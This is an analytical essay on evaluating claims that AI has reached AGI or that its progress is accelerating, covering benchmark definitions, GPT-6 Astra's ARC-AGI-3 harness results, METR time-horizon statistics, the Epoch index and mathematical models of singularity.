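| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

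The total more than doubled, but the scores in three of the ten domains did not change. GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling the plot of a film that the user showed it last weekend. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a companion article in AI Frontiers, describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". That is a fair description of its score but a poor guide to how much work remains. The missing points may be much harder to gain than the earlier ones, so I would not use the score to predict a date for AGI. In August 2026, the website run by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so their scale had no official score for a 2026 system.

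Hendrycks and colleagues chose their tests because they work on people, but they may not work the same way on machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a comparison in which ranking language models by their scores on human psychological tests gave a different order from ranking them by their behavior on matching tasks. The ten-domain framework also has no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand, so two careful graders could arrive at different totals.

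### GPT-6 Astra under three definitions

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang tied his September claim about GPT-6 Astra to a definition, a test or a threshold. Whether their claims are true depends heavily on which definition the reader chooses.

Chollet's definition is the most favourable of the three I compare here, because Astra's best-known result comes from a test of it.

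ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan a way to win. People can solve all of them. Frontier models at first made almost no progress. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on launch day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools, what information it keeps between requests, and how it handles long conversations. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses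 long conversations.

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter, far above its best Standard score. The adapter also cost less, with the 99.9% run costing $18,817 and the 62.7% run $26,098. The effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia.

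OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. The complaint has some merit, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago, while a model that loses everything except its notes does not. But a shared interface is the only way to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions.

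Reports also conflict about who can use the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers, but TNW says it relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both may be partly right if outside programmers can use the features with OpenAI's models but rival companies cannot use them with their own. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels each.

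On the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That comes close to meeting Chollet's definition, but only within these games. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but declines to call Astra an AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is complex and open-ended. A system that learns unfamiliar puzzles efficiently may or may not be able to learn "any skill a human can".

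Under the Charter's definition, the question is open because the most relevant evidence is missing. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI's announcement included no GDPval score. The announcement gave Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, as 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly half the time per task. Many jobs involve operating a computer, but few involve only that. TNW adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor on one economically weighted set of tasks. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, OpenAI also reported a score of 80% on its own new benchmark, but that benchmark covers errands such as shopping and meal planning, which are mostly unpaid.

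Astra probably does not meet the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. If, like GPT-5, it scores zero for storing long-term memories, it cannot get more than 90%. The adapter that lifted Astra to 99.9% on another test might earn it little credit here, because Hendrycks and colleagues regard using a long working memory to make up for missing long-term memory as a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a weakness.

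*Levels of AGI* classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI in 2023, and Astra is much more capable, so by that paper's standard AI has already become general.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

A demanding alternative is a list of tasks that opponents agreed on in advance. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten by the end of 2027:

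1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel, reading between the lines as people do.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Pick up almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
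7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check.

Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if AI falls short, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if it succeeds. The terms of their bet cover most of the choices a tester has to make. Using a separate system for each of the ten tasks would not count, although some tailoring is allowed. The resources used should be modest, and they suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges decides whether AI has succeeded.

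Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as near the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that completed all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need two from the hardest group to pass. Very few humans could pass. Both men agree that success would be strong evidence of generality, but a system could match a well-educated adult at everything and still fail.

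*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In the summer of 2026 he counted no more than two solved, but he has a stake in the bet, and he counted before Astra's release. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth task, though turn-based puzzles are a small part of "almost any new video game".

### How the check goes wrong

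A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI claims that Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3, the mathematics test FrontierMath Tier 4 and the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. All three consist of problems whose solutions can be checked, but much human work is not like that. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expects Astra to do best where solutions can be checked and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. He thinks the key question is how robust its abilities are. High scores can also come from training on questions very like those in the test. To check for this, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions, or using similar new ones, and seeing whether the score drops.

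An average score can also hide changes in particular abilities. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index in use at its launch, the same as the model it replaced. But its hallucination rate on the firm's knowledge test had fallen from 92% to 51%, and its results on several other tests had got worse.

A single score summarizes a model's abilities less well than it used to. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports that in 2023 and 2024, one combined score captured 92% of the variation between models on four benchmarks, so a model that did well on one nearly always did well on the others. After reasoning models arrived, the figure fell to 64%. Four benchmarks are not many, but the result fits the uneven profile that Hendrycks and colleagues found and is a good reason to ask for the separate scores.

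Comparing two scores is also misleading if they come from different harnesses. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits that it did too. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra got 62.7%. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

Published figures can also change. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five results had changed, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was more forgiving, and said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a figure, which would help under either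 interpretation.

The hardest error to spot is choosing the definition after seeing the result. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim only under the family that counts performance on chosen tasks. It was inconclusive under the economic family and did not support the claim under the other three. He did all the scoring himself and nobody has replicated it, but he convincingly explains the result by pointing out that whoever makes the claim can also pick the tasks.

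*Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that companies' definitions of AGI become entangled with the strengths of their own models. It cites Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who compared Claude's coding with that of the company's top engineers to support the idea that some models have reached a kind of AGI. Critics can do the opposite and raise the standard whenever a system meets it. Writing down the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark before the test guards against both. For the same reason, the earlier warning makes ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra an AGI more credible.

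### Has the term lost its use?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks people should stop talking about AGI. She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AGI was a distant prospect, the differences between these ideas hardly mattered, and the term was a handy way to refer to something beyond the narrow systems of the 2000s, which could each do one thing, such as filter spam. The differences matter now because AI's abilities have improved unevenly. Today's best systems satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others', whereas with even progress AI might have met them all at about the same time.

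Toner thinks the term AGI now misleads because three people in one conversation can use it to mean a current chatbot with tools, an AI that could run civilisation, and a conscious machine. OpenAI alone has used at least two definitions: the one in its Charter and "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Toner would rather people who expect a great change name the milestone they think will cause it, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans for energy and chips. People who only mean that AI has a long way to go can say so, or talk about superintelligence, which she thinks is still far enough away for the term's vagueness to be harmless.

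Within a single framework, a stated definition with published scores makes the term useful again. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their paper to provide one, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a similar cognitive framework from Google DeepMind, along with a public contest to build the tests. Other people can check and dispute a statement such as "GPT-5 scores 57% on the Hendrycks scale, with nothing for long-term memory storage." This helps public debate less, because several precise definitions would still share one name, and headline writers will usually keep the name and drop the definition.

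Hendrycks and colleagues are also closer to Toner's view than the disagreement suggests. They reserve "AGI" for human-level cognition and give separate names to an AI that can do all AI research alone, one that can sustain itself indefinitely, and one that makes human labour obsolete. They note that some of these systems could arrive before or after AGI. Toner's argument is strongest when a speaker uses "AGI" on its own. A speaker who also gives a definition, a test and a score has met most of her objection, and the term then adds very little.

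## How to check a claim that progress is accelerating

Checking whether AI progress is accelerating takes a series of measurements and some arithmetic. The method is the same for benchmark scores, chip prices and national output:

1. Choose the series, and decide which systems belong in it, before looking at the answer.
2. Say why its scale suits the question.
3. Plot the logarithm of the series against time. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and acceleration in the strict sense bends the line upwards.
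4. Work out the growth rate in two or more periods that don't overlap.
5. Check whether the difference between the rates is bigger than the error in them.

The last step is the easiest to skip, and it decides the first example below.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed at a stated rate. A 50% horizon of one hour means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert an hour, not that it can work unattended for an hour.

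METR (2026) set out the method in a March post. Each model attempts about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, typically eight times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer.

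The horizons below come from a table METR (2026) published in January. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later horizon to the earlier one.

| Period | Horizon | Days | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.5 to 60 minutes | 713 | 4.1 | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 273 | 2.4 | 113 days |

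Each doubling took about a third less time in the second period. On its face, that is acceleration in the strict sense.

The error is large, though. METR's confidence intervals run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4, from 32 to 106 for Sonnet and from 170 to 729 for Opus 4.5. Sonnet's interval matters most, because an error there makes growth look slower in one period and faster in the other. If Sonnet's true horizon were 92 minutes, which is within its interval, the doubling time would be 151 days in both periods and there would be no acceleration.

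A rough significance test leads to the same conclusion. The two rates are 2.1 and 3.2 doublings a year. If we treat METR's ranges as 95% intervals with independent errors, the difference of 1.1 has a standard error of about 1.1, so it falls short of the usual threshold of two standard errors. The test is probably too strict, because the models attempted largely the same tasks, and an unlucky mix of tasks would tend to push all three horizons in the same direction. A speed-up seems more likely than not, but these three points don't establish it.

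A different choice of endpoints can remove the acceleration. METR also tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. If the first period starts there, its doubling time is 117 days, almost the same as in the second period. If the second period is split at GPT-5 (214 minutes, August 2025), the doubling time is 89 days before GPT-5 and 188 days after it, so the same table could be used to argue that progress slowed in late 2025.

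Fitting one line through all the models avoids picking endpoints. METR's fits give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These periods overlap, and each later one contains fewer models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, notes that the first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points. Its author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* reports a later fit, with models up to April 2026, that gives about 129 days since 2023. That is almost unchanged from January, so the later fit shows neither the expected slowdown nor a further speed-up.

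The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. In January METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new suite lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. On the old suite, the doubling times in the worked example would be 211 and 115 days, so the acceleration appears on both suites.

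In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a small, biased sample of people. This is a serious criticism of the horizons, but it matters less for acceleration. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The bias could create a false appearance of acceleration only if it differed between short and long tasks. It might differ, because METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

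### Errors at the top of the range

In March 2026, METR found that its curve-fitting had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty made all the curves too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and Sonnet's stayed the same, the second doubling time in the example would rise from 113 days to about 130.

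Noise in the task lengths probably also inflates the latest models' horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labeled lengths. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. The effect was small for models before Opus 4.5. Both errors therefore inflate the end of the series, where they are easiest to mistake for acceleration.

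The suite also has too few hard tasks. None takes a person more than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest in early 2026. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

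When a model fails few of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Counting only the tasks that METR keeps private cut the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

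By a second measure, however, progress slowed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates time horizons on a separate set of machine-learning tasks, using a language model to predict how long people would need. A single exponential with a doubling time of 4.8 months fits the results. Splitting the series at o1-preview gives a doubling time of about 3.8 months from June 2023 to September 2024, and about 6.5 months from then to February 2026. This comparison has the same weakness as the one above, because it depends on a single model in the middle of the series.

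### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks saturate, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into one scale that researchers can use to compare models released years apart. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reported that the best score began to rise faster around April 2024. The score then rose at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year into September 2026.

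On this index, progress accelerated once and then continued at the faster pace. In September 2026, someone could therefore have been right to say that progress "has accelerated", referring to 2024, or that it "isn't accelerating", referring to the two years since.

A newer result is some evidence against the view that progress has been steady. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. A record alone doesn't show acceleration, since any rising series keeps setting them. A score above the trend is more relevant, but about half the points used to fit any trend line also fall above it. Several more models would have to score above the old line to show that the slope had changed.

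Stronger evidence comes from inside one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no change in speed, so the difference is bigger than the statistical error.

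Part of the result depends on models that the public has not seen. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. A one-off jump and a lasting rise in the growth rate look alike at first, and only later measurements can tell them apart. The three newest internal models made a single jump much less plausible. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the line as suddenly becoming about twice as steep around October 2025.

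This can be consistent with Epoch's steady 14 to 16 points, because Epoch's figure tracks the best public model from any company, and one company can speed up by catching up with its rivals while the frontier advances at the same pace as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. METR estimates the pace at close to double the earlier one, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. I take the finding as good evidence that one leading company's benchmark scores accelerated, and weaker evidence of acceleration across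 the field.

METR replaced its ageing task suite two weeks later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities continue to improve exponentially. Exponential growth could mean a constant growth rate, so that description alone doesn't show whether the rate is still rising.

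### The same progress on different scales

The second step is to justify the scale, because the same data can show steady progress on one scale and accelerating progress on another. Ord (2026) gives an example from chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. So if chess programs' Elo ratings rise in a straight line, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

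Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points a year on an opponent who never improves, and ignore draws.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same games, progress is linear in the second column and exponential in the third, but slows almost to a stop in the fourth. Ord doubts that there is always a correct answer about which scale is the natural one. In practice, the purpose of the measurement can often determine which scale to use. For example, a tournament organiser who wants to know how often the human will win needs the last column.

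The Epoch index behaves more like Elo than like odds. Epoch fits it with a model in which each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor. The zero point is arbitrary, so a rise from 150 to 165 isn't a 10% improvement. Taking the logarithm of the index would be a mistake, because its points already work like logarithms. If the index rises by the same number of points each year, the odds grow exponentially at a steady rate. Progress is accelerating if the index gains more points each year than the year before.

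Time horizons have a similar problem. Ord compares them to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before something goes wrong. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work, its 50% horizon is about 69 minutes. Halving the chance to 0.5% doubles the horizon to about 138 minutes, and halving it again doubles the horizon again. Over the same two halvings, reliability per minute rises in shrinking steps, from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%. The horizon is useful for deciding how long a job to hand over, but it is a much less obvious measure of how intelligent the model is.

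Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

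In the worked example, this makes the acceleration look bigger than the doubling times suggest. Most of the climb from GPT-4 to Sonnet, from 3.5 minutes to 60, was in the range where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so the first period's progress shrinks when measured by difficulty. The climb from Sonnet to Opus 4.5 did not benefit in this way. METR's correction and the noise in task lengths make the acceleration look smaller. Without a full recalculation, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

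### The knee of the curve

On an ordinary linear axis, steady exponential growth always looks nearly flat at first and then shoots upwards, and the position of the bend depends on where the chart ends. The bend, often called the "knee of the curve", therefore doesn't show that something changed there, though many claims of acceleration rest on it.

If a quantity doubles every year and the top of a linear chart is its latest value, the line stays in the bottom 5% of the chart until about 4.3 years before the right-hand edge, because 2^4.3 is about 20. The same quantity therefore seems to take off around 2012 on a chart that ends in 2016, and around 2022 on one that ends in 2026. This arithmetic is behind Anil Seth's remark to Live Science about exponential curves.

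Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so the false knee disappears. Any bend that remains is either a real change in the growth rate or noise. Seth's remark is not evidence that progress is steady, because an exponential curve and one with a rising growth rate both look dramatic on an ordinary axis.

### From AI to technology and the economy

Acceleration in technology as a whole is harder to check because there is no agreed measure of it. Kurzweil tried to measure it with milestones. Besides his charts of computing, he plotted events from the origin of life to the personal computer, with how long ago each event happened on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events fall close to a straight line, with less and less time between events towards the present.

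Critics objected that Kurzweil had selected the milestones himself. He responded by combining lists from 15 sources, including encyclopaedias and other scientists, and still got a straight line. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his argument, but all the lists might share a bias. Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate but people remember fewer of the older ones, so that events ten times as old are listed a tenth as often. The gaps between listed events would then grow in proportion to their age, and the chart would show a straight line even though progress had not accelerated. A chart drawn in 1900 would have shown events crowding towards 1900.

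Population and output avoid this problem because economists can estimate them without deciding which events were important. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rates of both had increased substantially over the past million years, roughly in proportion to the population at the time. This is acceleration in the strict sense, but it does not have to continue. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen to around 1% or less.

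In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposes tests for whether a similar acceleration is coming from computing. He argues that the answer depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour. Suppose the price of computing halves. If firms respond by buying more than twice as much, computing takes up a growing share of their spending, and its rapid improvement contributes more to economic growth. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and growth depends increasingly on the parts of the economy that improve slowly. The same reasoning applies to what consumers buy.

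If the economy is approaching a singularity, spending should shift towards information goods as they get cheaper, capital should earn a rising share of national income, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus found that capital's share had risen but productivity growth had not accelerated, and he concluded that the singularity was "not near". His data predate recent language models, so although the tests still apply, his result is now more useful as a baseline than as evidence about those models' effects.

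Productivity figures, like time horizons, are uncertain enough that small changes may be noise. US output per hour grew at close to 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, then at about 1.5% until 2019, and by more than 2% in 2024. The 2024 rate is within the range of earlier decades. If yearly growth varies around its average by about one percentage point, the difference between two five-year averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Growth would then have to rise by about 1.3 points, or two standard errors, and stay at the higher rate for five years to show a clear change. Slow productivity growth today is therefore weak evidence against a recent acceleration in AI, and a single good year would also be weak evidence that economic growth is accelerating.

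Inputs such as computing capacity are easier to count than output. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is very fast growth, but a single rate for a single period can't show acceleration, and more computing power doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more useful work.

Benchmarks are biased towards work that a computer can mark, which is another reason for caution. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America reports that its staff did not find any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If progress speeds up on easily marked tasks but not on those that call for judgment, an index built from the first kind will overstate the acceleration in the work as a whole.

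Companies' records of real work give mixed support to this worry. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmark horizons suggest, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations had predicted. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October, which is rapid improvement but again gives only one growth rate.

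Even a large acceleration in what AI can do might add little to growth in output. Suppose AI suddenly becomes able to do a tenth of the economy's work for free, and the people it replaces move to the remaining work and are just as productive there. Output would rise by about 11%. If firms take ten years to adopt the technology, that adds roughly one percentage point a year to growth until they finish. For output growth to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over further tasks at a rising rate, and firms would have to adopt it just as quickly.

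## How to tell exponential growth from a mathematical singularity

A quantity that grows exponentially is finite on every date, whereas a quantity with a mathematical singularity passes every finite value by a particular date. Growth can also be faster than exponential without a singularity, if its percentage growth rate keeps rising but the quantity stays finite on every date. Which of these a model produces depends on how strongly each gain in capability speeds up the next one, and on how long that feedback takes.

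### One equation, three kinds of growth

Many models of AI systems that help to build better AI systems use the same equation, in which A is some measure of capability:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left-hand side is how fast A is rising at a given moment, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r is the strength of the feedback. Doubling A leaves the speed of improvement unchanged if r is 0, doubles it if r is 1, and quadruples it if r is 2.

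To solve the equation, collect A on one side and time on the other, then integrate. If A starts at 1, the result for any r except 1 is:

A^(1−r) = 1 + (1−r) × k × t

When r is below 1, the right-hand side rises in a straight line and A grows roughly as a power of time. With r = 0.5, for example, it eventually grows as the square of time, and any exponential will overtake it in the end. When r is exactly 1, the solution is A = e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth. When r is above 1, the right-hand side falls, and it reaches zero at the blow-up time:

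t* = 1 / ((r−1) × k)

The left-hand side is now A raised to a negative power, which is zero only if A is infinite. If A starts at A₀ instead of 1, the blow-up time is A₀^(1−r) / ((r−1) × k). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives the same formula.

The table uses k = 0.693 a year, the value at which A doubles every year when r is 1.

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Infinite after |
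|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 20 | Never |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | 4.4 | 70 | 135,000 | 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | – | – | 2.9 years |

Following the doublings makes it easier to see where the infinity comes from. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes about 0.85 years and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many of these intervals add up to only 2.9 years, so A doubles infinitely often within that time. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so the total time has no limit.

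The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how little feedback a singularity requires. He had expected an exponent of 2 to be tame, but *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. As the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity comes later but still at a finite date. With the figures in the table, r = 1.01 would put it 144 years away.

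### Population growth as a precedent

The best-known historical case for r above 1 is human population growth. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains it with two assumptions. The first is that each person is equally likely to invent something and everyone can use every invention, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits how many people the land can feed, so population grows in step with technology. Together they imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. The absolute increase is then proportional to the square of population, as Korotayev points out in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, so r is 2. This is called hyperbolic growth, after the shape of its curve.

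Kremer's figures fit this quite well until recently. In the year 1 there were about 170 million people, and the population was growing by 0.06% a year. By 1900 there were 1.6 billion, growing by 0.8%, and by 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2%. Across the whole series, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people. With that slope and the 1960 population, the blow-up formula gives an infinite population about 63 years later, in 2023.

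Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a similar calculation in 1960, and their date was Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumed they were joking. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that their curve did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but that actual growth began to fall behind it around 1993.

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise, and people with higher incomes have fewer children. Better technology then no longer leads to proportionally more inventors, so the feedback weakens and growth slows even without a shortage of food or space.

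The fit for earlier periods is also disputed. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. It argues that one jump in growth rates at the start of the modern era fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola does. If so, population history gives little support to the idea that growth naturally feeds on itself in this way. Even if Kremer is right, the precedent is a long period of hyperbolic growth that ended well short of infinity.

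### Replacing people with machines

AI could in principle restore the missing link, because computers can add researchers without anyone having children. Ord shows the effect with a standard equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β is positive if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential.

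Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research. Research labour L is then the available computing power C multiplied by A. Substituting C × A for L turns the exponent on A into 1 + λ − β. With computing power held constant, this is the equation from the start of the section, and r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, that is, whenever the gain from adding researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord notes that this describes an explosion in efficiency, or in the quantity of labour, and does not model the growth of intelligence itself.

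Solomonoff (1985) made the same substitution in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years under human researchers, and that it would halve in two once AI systems had doubled the size of the research community. With a constant budget, the community in his equations grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. He calculated that it would become infinite in 4.6 years if the budget could initially buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year, in 11.1 years if it could buy a tenth, and in 21.5 years if it could buy a hundredth. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore made the time to the singularity less than five times as long.

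Solomonoff did not take the result literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He identified the weak point in his own equations as the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" but thought a hundredfold increase within 11 years very likely.

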